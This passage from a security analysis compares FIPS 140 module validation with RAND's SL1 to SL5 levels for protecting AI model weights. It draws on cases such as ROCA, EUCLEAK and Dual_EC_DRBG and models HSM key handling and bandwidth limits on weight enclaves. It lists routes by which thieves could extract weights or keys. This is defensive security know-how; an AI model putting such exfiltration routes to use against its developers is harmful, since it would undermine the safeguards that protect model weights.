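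Laboratories couldn't have caught the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG with an algorithm test, because a correct implementation gives exactly the expected output. As 808bits points out, the certificates were always accurate. NIST made the mistake when it approved the algorithm, and laboratories take NIST's list of approved algorithms as given.

### ROCA: real primes with too little randomness

In RSA, a widely used public-key method, the key's owner chooses two large secret prime numbers and publishes their product. Anyone who can work out the primes from the product has the private key. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed that a library from the chip manufacturer Infineon chose its primes from a much smaller set than it should have. The flaw became known as ROCA.

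Every prime p from the library had this form:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is a known constant, made by multiplying together the first few dozen or more primes, so only k and a are secret. In a 512-bit RSA key, each prime has 256 bits, but M is so large that little is left for k and a:

unpredictable bits per prime = 37 for k + 62 for a = 99

Keys this short have long been out of date, but the same structure weakened 2048-bit keys, then the most common length. An attacker needed only the public key and enough computing time. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would take an average of about 50 years on one processor, or a month on 600.

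The key generation requirement should have prevented ROCA. The library's random bits were fine, so testing the noise source wouldn't have helped. Its numbers really were prime, so the keys worked. The problem showed up only in the statistics of many keys. Nemec and colleagues noticed that the primes left unevenly distributed remainders when divided by small numbers, and worked out the formula that generated them without seeing Infineon's code. A laboratory could have collected keys and done the same, but checking that a key works doesn't require that analysis.

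The library was in some devices validated under FIPS 140-2 and in others certified under Common Criteria at EAL5+, near the upper end of that scheme's seven assurance levels. Many vendors' products included the library, so no single FIPS level applies to ROCA. For some affected products, this report identifies only a Common Criteria certificate. Infineon described its TPM, a security chip for computers, as certified at EAL4, and the Estonian identity card used a chip with a French Common Criteria certificate.

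The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017 and went public in October. CERT/CC's *Infineon RSA library does not properly generate RSA key pairs* (2017) identified the library as version 1.02.013. Infineon developed a software update for its TPMs, but many smart cards kept the library in read-only memory, so their owners couldn't fix it. Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2017-01* (2017) confirmed that the flaw affected some uses of the YubiKey 4, a small device that people plug in to log in or sign documents.

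The affected products were hard to find from their certificates. According to Janovsky and colleagues, a warning sent to EU governments in June 2017 named products from a company that built on Infineon's chips, but not Infineon itself. Estonia's card used the same library on a different certified chip, so following references between certificates didn't lead to it. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before elections in which people could vote online with the card. Nemec and colleagues found weak keys for 55 percent of a sample of 130,152 citizens.

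### EUCLEAK: a signal that testers didn't have to measure

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes another flaw in Infineon's library, this time in elliptic-curve signatures. The time taken by one step of the calculation depended on a secret value, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed the differences. Someone who measured the emissions closely enough could recover the private key and make a working copy of the device. Roche's company, NinjaLab, demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci.

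Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) confirms that the flaw affected the FIPS versions of the YubiKey 5 (before firmware 5.7) and the YubiHSM 2, a small HSM (before version 2.4.0). Yubico rated the flaw as moderate, at 4.9 out of 10. An attacker needs the device, specialized equipment and sometimes the owner's PIN.

FIPS 140-2 had no general pass/fail test for attacks of this kind. It put them under "mitigation of other attacks," which applied only if the vendor claimed a defense. NIST's *Certificate #3204* (2018) lists this area as "N/A" for the earlier YubiKey 4 module, which used a chip from the same Infineon family.

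Common Criteria evaluators are free to look for attacks, yet they missed this flaw in about 80 evaluations over 14 years, by NinjaLab's count. Giving the FIPS 140 laboratories the same freedom might not have been enough to catch it.

Yubico learned of the flaw on April 19, 2024. On May 21 it released YubiKey firmware 5.7, which uses Yubico's own library instead of Infineon's. It announced YubiHSM 2.4 on September 2. YubiKeys can't receive firmware updates, and Yubico decided against a replacement program. When it published the advisory in September, the FIPS version of 5.7 was still awaiting validation.

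### The YubiKey that was weaker because of its self-tests

The CMVP validated the YubiKey 4 module (certificate #3204) on June 21, 2018, at Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. In March 2019, Yubico found that the validated keys could use predictable numbers just after they powered up, a flaw that FIPS 140 had helped to create.

According to Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019), the self-tests that FIPS 140-2 required at power-up left predictable data in the memory buffer where the device kept its random values. The first operations after power-up used this data before the device refilled the buffer. This might hardly matter for a server card that runs for years, but a YubiKey powers up every time someone plugs it in.

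Elliptic-curve signatures suffered most. Each signature needs a fresh secret number, typically of 256 bits, and up to 80 of those bits could be predictable:

bits still unknown = 256 − 80 = 176

An attacker could not guess 176 unknown bits, but every signature made with a partly known number reveals a little about the private key, and an attacker with several such signatures could combine this information to reconstruct the key. RSA keys lost at most 80 bits out of 2,048 or more, and Yubico did not consider that enough to put the keys in immediate danger.

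The random number generator and the self-tests both worked. The mistake was in how the device passed data between parts of its code, so a tester who checked each part separately could miss it.

Only the FIPS series had this flaw, so on this point customers were safer with the ordinary YubiKey. The FIPS rules required extra code, which can contain mistakes, but they did not require Yubico to leave test data in the buffer. 808bits therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that the FIPS requirements caused the flaw.

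Yubico fixed the flaw in firmware 4.4.5 and replaced customers' devices. The CMVP revoked the certificate and gave the reason as "The firmware versions have a security flaw." 808bits also claims that Yubico could ship the replacements only after NIST had certified the new firmware. But Yubico wrote in June 2019 that it had been shipping the new version since April 30 and that certification was still in progress.

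### Would a higher level have helped?

| Case | FIPS 140 status | Effect of a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| USB drives | Level 2 (reports differ on Kingston) | Possibly some, through stricter authentication |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | On the approved list for every level | None |
| ROCA | In validated products from several vendors | None, because the rules for generating keys are the same at every level |
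| EUCLEAK | FIPS versions of the YubiKey 5 and YubiHSM 2 | Little or none under FIPS 140-2 |
| YubiKey FIPS, 2019 | Level 2, with Level 3 physical security | None, because every level requires self-tests |

Whether Level 3 would have prevented the flaw in the USB drives depends on what the vendor puts inside the module's boundary. IronKey (2010), a competitor, advertised that its own drives were Level 3 and called this "a far higher standard" than Level 2. Level 3 does require a module to identify the individual operator, which makes it harder to let a program on the computer decide whether to unlock the drive. But IronKey had an obvious interest in promoting Level 3, and a Level 2 drive that checked the password itself would also have avoided the problem.

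Validation at FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or 4 could help detect the EUCLEAK flaw once the CMVP requires a test for non-invasive attacks. The laboratory would still have to measure the right operation closely enough.

EUCLEAK also required opening the YubiKey's plastic casing to bring a probe close to the chip. But even at Level 4, FIPS 140-2 requires only a hard coating on a single chip, and the coating need not block electromagnetic signals. None of the other four cases required opening a device, so physical protection, which accounts for much of the difference between levels, was irrelevant to them. That only one case involved opening a device may partly reflect which flaws become public. Researchers get more attention for a flaw in millions of devices than for opening one HSM, and a thief who opened one would not disclose it.

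Janovsky and colleagues compared the assurance levels of products certified under Common Criteria with the number and average severity of vulnerabilities that became public while each product's certificate was valid. Assurance level had a correlation of −0.02 with the number of vulnerabilities and −0.28 with their average severity, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Products at higher levels tended to have less severe flaws, but hardly fewer of them. The comparison leaves out smart cards, and different kinds of product tend to seek different levels, so it doesn't prove that the extra scrutiny made the flaws less severe.

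### Flaws that testing caught before release

A list of failures leaves out every module that a laboratory sent back for repairs, but NIST has collected figures on those modules from the laboratories.

Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reports that 80 of 164 modules submitted for evaluation (49 percent) had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management, and that 88 of 332 algorithms (27 percent) had security flaws. A 2011 NIST handout, *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, reports flaws in 61 percent of modules, all corrected during testing. The companion handout, *ITL's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP)*, reports flaws in 8 percent of algorithms.

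NIST concluded that without the program, the government would have had less than a 50 percent chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. This is probably too strong, because vendors might test their products more carefully if no laboratory were going to check them. NIST's handout also doesn't separate flaws that an attacker could have used from minor departures from the standard, and both NIST and the laboratories look better when the number of flaws found is high.

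Still, even if only one in ten of these flaws was dangerous, testing would have removed a dangerous flaw from about 6 of every 100 modules before anyone bought them, so it seems to have some value. 808bits is scathing about the certificates, but even it credits the program with driving out a generation of bogus encryption products and considers "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum for buyers.

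Public documents have also helped researchers find flaws. Janovsky and colleagues cite earlier research by Cohney and colleagues, who discovered critically flawed random number generators by reading FIPS 140 security policies.

NIST has also tightened the rules, for example on noise sources and on vulnerabilities already public when a vendor submits a module. The rule on known vulnerabilities addresses a real problem, since about 41 percent of the vulnerabilities that Janovsky and colleagues matched to Common Criteria products had become public before the product was certified. But stricter rules on noise sources would not have prevented ROCA or the 2019 YubiKey flaw, because neither flaw came from the noise source.

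### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

With over 5,000 validated modules, it's tempting to divide:

5 / 5,000 = 0.1 percent

This number means nothing. The five cases were chosen because they are well known and show different causes, so they aren't a random sample. They cover more than five modules, since ROCA alone affected products from several companies and Dual_EC_DRBG was available to every vendor. The calculation also counts a module as sound if nobody has looked for a flaw in it.

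A systematic search runs into similar trouble, as the Common Criteria figures show. Janovsky and colleagues matched certified products by name to entries in NIST's public vulnerability database. They found at least one vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates and 274 of 3,725 archived ones:

share of all certificates = (88 + 274) / (1,631 + 3,725) ≈ 7 percent

But their program could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database at all. If those are the only ones for which it could have found a vulnerability, the result is very different:

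share of matched certificates = 362 / 684 ≈ 53 percent

The higher figure is no more reliable than the lower one, because products often get into the database when someone reports a flaw in them. Some matches are also wrong. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 89 percent were correct.

The search worked least well for smart cards, which resemble HSMs more closely than most certified products do. It found only two distinct vulnerabilities, affecting 23 certificates, 16 of them through ROCA. According to Janovsky and colleagues, this is because the smart-card industry doesn't use the public database as its main way of reporting flaws.

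HSMs are hard for outsiders to study too. Unmitigated Risk notes that vendors almost never publish HSM firmware and often encrypt the copies that do get out, so independent researchers may see less of the code than a determined attacker does. Nemec and colleagues object that certification can award a product extra credit when its design is hard to obtain. They argue that this secrecy delays the discovery of flaws, so more devices are in use by the time someone finds one. A short list of known HSM flaws could therefore mean either that the devices have few flaws or that few people have been able to check them.

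## How the two sets of levels compare

FIPS 140 levels can't be converted into SL1 to SL5, the security levels (SLs) that RAND proposed for AI model weights, although both scales rise in numbered steps. A FIPS 140 level describes one device, while an SL describes how well a whole organization can protect its model weights from theft.

RAND (2024) defined each SL by the attackers an organization could probably stop, from amateurs at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. It also recommended security measures for each level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains detailed draft requirements for SL5.

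| | FIPS 140 Levels 1 to 4 | SL1 to SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Object graded | One version of a cryptographic module, inside a boundary that the vendor declares | An organization's protection of its weights, including networks, buildings, staff and suppliers |
| Basis of the grade | Features on a published list | The class of attacker that the organization could probably stop, with recommended measures for each level |
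| Attacks covered | Those that the standard's eleven areas address, at the module's boundary | Theft or copying of the weights by any route |
| Evidence | A laboratory's test report, backed by documents and source code | No standard test; expert judgment links measures to attackers |
| Assessor | An accredited laboratory, then the CMVP | No accredited assessor; under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief may accredit its facilities |
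| Expiry | Usually five years, or sooner if the CMVP revokes the certificate | No certificate, so no end date |
| Weakest part | The lowest area rating sets the overall level, but nothing outside the boundary counts | Any route open to that class of attacker defeats the claim |

The last row probably matters most in practice. The tax agency's card keeps its rating even if the agency runs the server badly, but an AI company's rating has to cover every server that holds its weights, because a thief could steal the weights from any of them.

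### Why Level 4 is not SL4 or SL5

FIPS 140 Level 4 and SL4 share a number by coincidence. Level 4 is the highest of four levels for devices, while SL4 is the second-highest of five levels for organizations.

The SL5 draft's use of FIPS 140 shows how loosely the two scales are related. Although the plan is meant to stop the strongest states, Thiergart and colleagues require only Level 3 or higher for the encryptors on links between facilities. They put two encryptors from different suppliers in series instead of requiring Level 4. This is likely because the devices sit in guarded rooms, where an envelope that detects drilling adds little protection. A second supplier helps more, because a flaw in one product probably won't be in the other. The draft leaves open whether several validated encryptors in series could secure a long-distance link against a state.

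Level 4 devices have also had flaws. The IBM 4758, an HSM, was the first commercial product to reach Level 4 under FIPS 140-1. Anderson writes in *Security Engineering* that he and his students put a lot of effort into attacking it between 2000 and 2005, and that IBM's later model fixed some of the bugs they found. Those bugs don't show that the group could have drilled through the device's envelope unnoticed. But Thiergart and colleagues consider an attacker far larger than a university group, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

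The FIPS 140 level of a company's hardware does not determine how secure its model weights are. A company could buy a Level 4 HSM for every server and still lose its weights if an engineer keeps a copy on a laptop. Another company might own no Level 4 device and resist much stronger attackers because it keeps its weights in one guarded building with almost no connection to the outside.

### IBM's ratings around 1990

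The choice between grading features and grading attackers goes back at least to IBM's work on physical security. Weingart, White and colleagues presented a rating system in *An evaluation system for the physical security of computing systems* (1990). Weingart's later survey, *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000), cites it among systems that rate computers by how hard a successful attack would be, so it was not purely feature-based.

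Abraham and colleagues, also at IBM, sorted the attackers themselves in 1991. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, reproduce their three classes:

- **Class I, clever outsiders,** are often very intelligent but may not know the system well. They have moderately sophisticated equipment and tend to exploit existing weaknesses.
- **Class II, knowledgeable insiders,** have specialist training and potential access to most of the system, often with highly sophisticated tools.
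- **Class III, funded organizations,** can assemble teams of specialists, design new attacks and use the most advanced tools. They may recruit Class II attackers.

RAND's five classes of attacker are a finer division of the same kind. RAND calls them operational capacity (OC) classes, and they run from amateurs at OC1 to the most capable states at OC5.

A summer-school lecture, ECRYPT (2006), also credits Abraham and colleagues with a scale of protection for devices, and attaches costs to it. Breaking a device at the second-highest level costs hundreds of thousands of euros and takes weeks to months. At the highest level, which the lecture illustrates with military and bank equipment, an attack costs over a million euros and takes months to years. Suppose a device only just qualifies for that level. Ignoring exchange rates, an SL5 attacker could break it with a tiny part of the budget:

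share of budget = 1 million / 1 billion = 0.1 percent

Weingart says the FIPS standard came out of continued work on such ratings. FIPS 140-1 still aimed to make attacks harder, but it specified features that a laboratory could check, such as seals, hard coatings and detection envelopes. A buyer could tell that a device had an envelope, but not how much it would cost to defeat. RAND's definition of its levels includes the attacker, as the earlier ratings did.

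### What each basis can and can't establish

The best argument for grading features is that testers can repeat the test. If lifting the lid must erase the key, two laboratories can each lift the lid and should get the same result. A vendor who disagrees with the result can ask for another test.

But a device can have a required feature and still lose its key. Weingart describes shaped charges, small explosives that cut precisely and can penetrate at up to 25,000 feet (7,620 meters) per second. Suppose the erasing circuit is 5 cm behind the cover of the tax agency's card:

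time to reach the circuit = 0.05 / 7,620 ≈ 0.0000066 seconds, or 6.6 microseconds

The charge might destroy the circuit before it reacts. The attacker would then have between a few seconds and a minute to restore power to the memory before the key fades. The card's sensor and circuit both worked, and a laboratory could have confirmed this.

Attacker classes come closer to what the buyer wants to know. An AI company worried about criminal gangs learns more from "probably stops criminal gangs" than from a list of coatings. The trouble is checking whether the claim is true. Nobody can order a state's best operation as a test. A company can hire a red team, specialists who attack a system with the owner's permission, but a few failed attacks don't prove much. Suppose each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and the team tries five times independently:

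chance that all five fail = 0.7^5 ≈ 17 percent

A company with poor security has about a one-in-six chance of a perfect result. Even a much longer run of failed attacks would be evidence only about attackers no better than the red team.

SL claims therefore depend heavily on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 experts and asked them to estimate which attackers could carry out which attacks. The published scores are rough averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some of their disagreements were significant. This seems a sensible way to plan defenses, but it would be a weak basis for refusing a certificate to a company that disputed the result.

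The abilities of each class of attacker also change over time. Anderson and Kuhn exposed a working smartcard chip with tools that cost $30 at a pharmacy. Machines that cut and rebuild the wiring inside a chip cost several million dollars in 1996, but attackers with little money could rent time on them. Students sometimes got access to professional laboratories through their courses. An unchanged device that was safe from Class I attackers one year could therefore be vulnerable to them the next. Weingart concluded that any evaluation of physical security depends on its date and needs repeating.

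A device's resistance also depends on where it is. For Anderson and Kuhn, the critical question is whether an attacker can get unsupervised access. They give the example of a security module that banks used for customers' PINs. A service engineer could disable its tamper protection on one visit and extract the keys on the next, but banks didn't consider this a problem because they kept the modules under observation and closely controlled service visits. An attacker-based grade for a device alone therefore needs an assumption about who can get to it. The SLs deal with this better because they cover the whole organization, including the people who supervise visitors.

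The Common Criteria method of rating attacks by the effort they take is a compromise between the two approaches, because the grade reflects an attacker's abilities but is tied to particular attacks. ENISA (2025), the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out how evaluators must apply it to "Hardware Devices with Security Boxes." The method works for a device that fits on a laboratory bench but would be much harder to apply to a company with several data centers and thousands of employees.

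Yee (2001), in *Security Metrology and the Monty Hall Problem*, doubts that any single number can rank systems by security, because different applications have different security needs. RAND's scale works best if each class of attacker can do everything the class below can. This is plausible at the top, since a state can recruit an insider as well as hack a network, but it's less clear lower down. A company might be able to stop a criminal gang attacking over the internet but not a resentful engineer with legitimate access, and a single number wouldn't show that difference.

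### A Level 4 HSM guarding a model

Suppose an AI company keeps its encrypted weights on drives. Sending a terabyte through an HSM every time the model starts would be slow, so the company uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key, which stays in a Level 4 HSM, encrypts the data key.

When a server needs to load the model, it sends the encrypted data key to the HSM. The HSM decrypts the data key, re-encrypts it for the server's accelerators (the processors that run AI models) and sends it back. The accelerators decrypt the data key and use it to decrypt the weights into their own memory. The readable weights and a copy of the data key are then outside the HSM's boundary.

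| What the thief does | Does the HSM prevent the theft? |
|---|---|
| Steals the drives | Yes. The weights on them are encrypted |
| Steals the drives and drills into the HSM | Yes, if the envelope works and no unprotected backup of the master key exists |
| Copies the encrypted files over the network | Yes, as long as both keys stay secret |
| Takes over a server that may load the model | No. The server's request to the HSM is authorized, and the thief can try to copy the weights after decryption |
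| Reads the weights from an accelerator's memory | No. The accelerator is outside the boundary |
| Saves an unencrypted copy during training, as an employee | No. That copy never passes through the HSM's controls |
| Trains an imitation on the model's answers | No. This takes neither the key nor the weights |

The last case may not look like theft, but RAND includes mimicry of the weights in its scope.

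The HSM's certificate alone doesn't entitle the company to any SL. An assessor would have to consider every route to the weights and judge the strongest attacker that the company could stop on each one. With invented judgments:

stored weights = 4, servers = 2, accelerators = 3, staff = 3

highest SL the company could claim = min(4, 2, 3, 3) = SL2

If the company had previously used a Level 3 HSM, the upgrade might have raised the HSM's FIPS 140 level from 3 to 4, but the company would have been at SL2 both before and after. To reach SL3, it would have to secure its servers, which the laboratory that tested the HSM did not examine.

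Another approach is to build more protection into the accelerator. Under the SL5 draft, the weights stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator, which encrypts them again before exporting anything the server can read. The draft also requires tamper protection for the parts that handle readable data. Thiergart and colleagues find that current products fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

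Even with better hardware, an attacker could combine several authorized operations to do something that nobody meant to authorize, which is also a problem for HSMs. For example, one program might be allowed to copy part of the weights into a buffer, and another to send out whatever the buffer holds. Thiergart and colleagues report that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should work on. Respondents ranked confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a processor works on it, fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Such a module would be the nearest equivalent to a hardware security module (HSM) for weights. The ranking shows that experts want one, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build it.

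### Why a rate limit protects weights but not keys

The draft also takes advantage of the size of the weights. Systems that can read them directly must sit in a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the network within a single facility. A physical limit on the enclave's outgoing bandwidth is supposed to keep the weights from leaving even if other defenses fail. RAND makes the more general point that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent.

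Take a 256-bit key and a model with a trillion parameters, the individual learned numbers, stored at one byte each. Suppose the limit is 1 Mbit/s, or a million bits per second. All of these figures are illustrative:

size of the key = 256 bits = 32 bytes

size of the weights = 1 trillion bytes = 1 TB = 8 trillion bits

time for the key to leave = 256 / 1,000,000 seconds = 256 microseconds

time for the weights to leave = 8 trillion / 1 million = 8 million seconds ≈ 93 days

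If the company notices the theft after a day and cuts the connection, the thief has 10.8 GB, or about 1 percent of the weights. Slowing the connection even to one bit per second wouldn't protect the key, because the thief would have all of it in 256 seconds.

The thief can shorten the 93 days to about 46 by rounding each parameter to half a byte, with some loss of quality. If the enclave has ten connections with a limit of 1 Mbit/s each, the thief can extract the full weights in about nine days, so the limit has to apply to their combined rate.

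The model's answers have to fit through the same limit. At one byte per character, 1 Mbit/s carries 125,000 characters per second. If each user receives 250 characters per second:

users served at once = 125,000 / 250 = 500

This may be enough for a research team, but not for a popular public service. RAND assumes that companies usually need to offer their models online, while the draft's network is for development, training and internal use. A company that does both would need a much looser limit for its public service or have to keep its most sensitive models internal.

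A rate limit also fails if the thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a backup copied at another site months earlier. The thief then needs only the 32-byte data key, which is small enough to slip out among the model's ordinary answers.

The draft's rules can put encrypted copies of the weights outside the enclaves, because anything too large for the bandwidth limit has to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. If a thief copies a drive on the way, the bandwidth limit no longer protects those weights and only the key does. The company could use a new key for each trip, keep it in HSMs at both ends and erase it after delivery, so that a thief who broke in later would find no key that opened the copied drive.

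The HSM and the rate limit therefore cover different risks, but together they still leave a gap in the example above. The data key is in the accelerators whenever the model runs, so an intruder who already has an encrypted copy of the weights can avoid both protections by taking the key from there.

### Which FIPS 140 practices could transfer

A **declared boundary** would transfer easily to model weights, and the Weight Enclave is already close to one. FIPS 140 lets the vendor choose the boundary, but an AI company should have to include every place that holds readable weights or a key that decrypts them. Assessors would also have to search for stray copies outside the boundary, which a FIPS 140 laboratory doesn't do.

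Published caveats would make a claim more informative than a bare number. For example, a company might state "SL3 for stored weights, no assurance for weights in use." Attackers could learn from this where to look, so the company might give the details only to regulators and large customers. It should still publish the scope of the claim, or the public will assume the number covers everything.

The **lowest-rating rule** suits weights well but needs one change. A thief can choose the weakest of several routes, while layers of defense on the same route add up. Weingart notes that a second layer requiring different tools and skills may not double the difficulty, but does increase it. Suppose a fence that stops only OC1 surrounds a vault that stops OC3:

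lowest of the two layers = min(1, 3) = 1

resistance of the whole route = at least 3

Assessors should rate each complete route and use the lowest of those ratings. Using the lowest rating of any single control would penalize the company for building the fence.

The SLs currently have no equivalent of FIPS 140's accredited testers. Under the SL5 draft, a company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits its facilities, so the company approves its own work. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' ranking put audit protocols for AI companies seventh. Three of that paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations. Independent accreditation would help, though assessors would face the same commercial pressure as FIPS 140 laboratories if the companies paid them. At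 SL4 and SL5, testers would also need to know how states attack, and much of that is secret, so governments would probably have to take part.

Expiry makes sense because, as Weingart says, attacks improve. Five years is too long for an AI company, which might replace its accelerators and most valuable model several times in that period. It would be better to set a shorter term and reassess the company whenever it opens a data center or gives another group of employees access to the weights.

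Certifying an **exact version** would fit worst. Suppose a company makes 20 changes a day to the systems around its weights, and an assessment takes 341 days, as long as Intel's module spent on the CMVP's list:

changes before the certificate arrives = 20 × 341 = 6,820

The certificate would describe a system that no longer existed. If the company froze its systems to keep the certificate valid, it would delay security fixes, which is already a problem for much simpler modules.

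Certifying exact versions could still work for the parts that change slowly, such as HSMs, network encryptors and the device that enforces the rate limit. It might also work inside a Weight Enclave, where Thiergart and colleagues allow only minimal software and require the company to test and sign all code before running it. For everything else, an assessor would do better to examine how the company approves changes than to certify one day's configuration.

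Networks raise a similar difficulty. A laboratory can list every port on a card and trace what passes through each one, but a company that serves its model from several clouds has far more connections, some of which belong to other companies. The SL5 draft avoids this problem by isolating the network from all outside networks. That makes the company's systems more like a cryptographic module and easier to assess in the same way, but few companies could run a public service on an isolated network.

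The FIPS 140 approach works least well for staff. A laboratory can test whether a card rejects a wrong password, but not whether an employee with the right password will sell the weights. The draft sorts staff into five tiers, with vetting that ranges from baseline checks to interviews with employees and their references, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting is enough for SL5 or whether governments have to be involved. Vetting is also harder to repeat than a physical test such as scraping epoxy, because two interviewers may disagree about the same engineer. Its results can also go out of date, for example if the engineer runs into debt a year later.

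An assessor could still check some things about staff in a repeatable way. They could count the people with access, confirm that the interviews took place, and try to enter a restricted room alone to see whether anyone stops them. But these checks again test for features, and a company could pass all of them while employing someone who would steal the weights.
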